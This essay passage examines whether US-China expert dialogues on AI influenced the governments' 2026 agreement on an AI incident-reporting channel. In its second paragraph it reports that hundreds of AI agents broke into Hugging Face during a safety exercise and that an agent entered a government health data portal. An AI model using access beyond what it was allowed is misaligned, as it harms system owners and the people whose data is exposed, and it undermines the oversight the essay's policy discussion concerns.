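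There is some evidence that these talks contributed to the agreements of 2026. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit to Beijing began, Xiao Qian published a list of narrow areas where the two countries could work together. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, it included technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Xiao had spent years discussing such subjects with Americans at the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Four months after the list was published, the governments agreed on an incident channel, and in November Bessent said he expected them to exchange testing methods.

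But others had the idea too. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed incident reporting and early warning two days later, and Washington and Moscow have had a crisis hotline since 1963. Officials also had a much stronger reason to act than a professor's proposal. Over the summer, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorized access of this kind was a likely trigger for the new channel.

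Some evidence suggests that expert dialogues have limited influence on governments. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was about five years old when the two governments met in Geneva, yet Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The officials who needed whatever the experts had learned about preparing such a conversation either didn't receive it or didn't use it. In September 2026 Kimmel was still urging both governments to ask outside experts for help and to get closer to the Track II meetings, which suggests that they weren't doing much of either.

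The unofficial talks most likely helped less visibly, by giving each country a group of people who had already discussed the subject with the other side and knew which proposals it would reject. No official in either government seems to have said publicly that a particular dialogue shaped the agreements. Officials may never say so, because the deniability that helps these talks continue also makes it hard for participants to claim credit.

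The incident channel gives them a more practical chance to be useful. Triolo thinks each government will first need rules that make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two will then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An unofficial group could draft a reporting threshold and test it on imaginary cases, such as an AI agent that accidentally shuts down a hospital's computers. If its members dated the draft and sent it to both governments, historians could at least compare it with whatever the governments later adopt.
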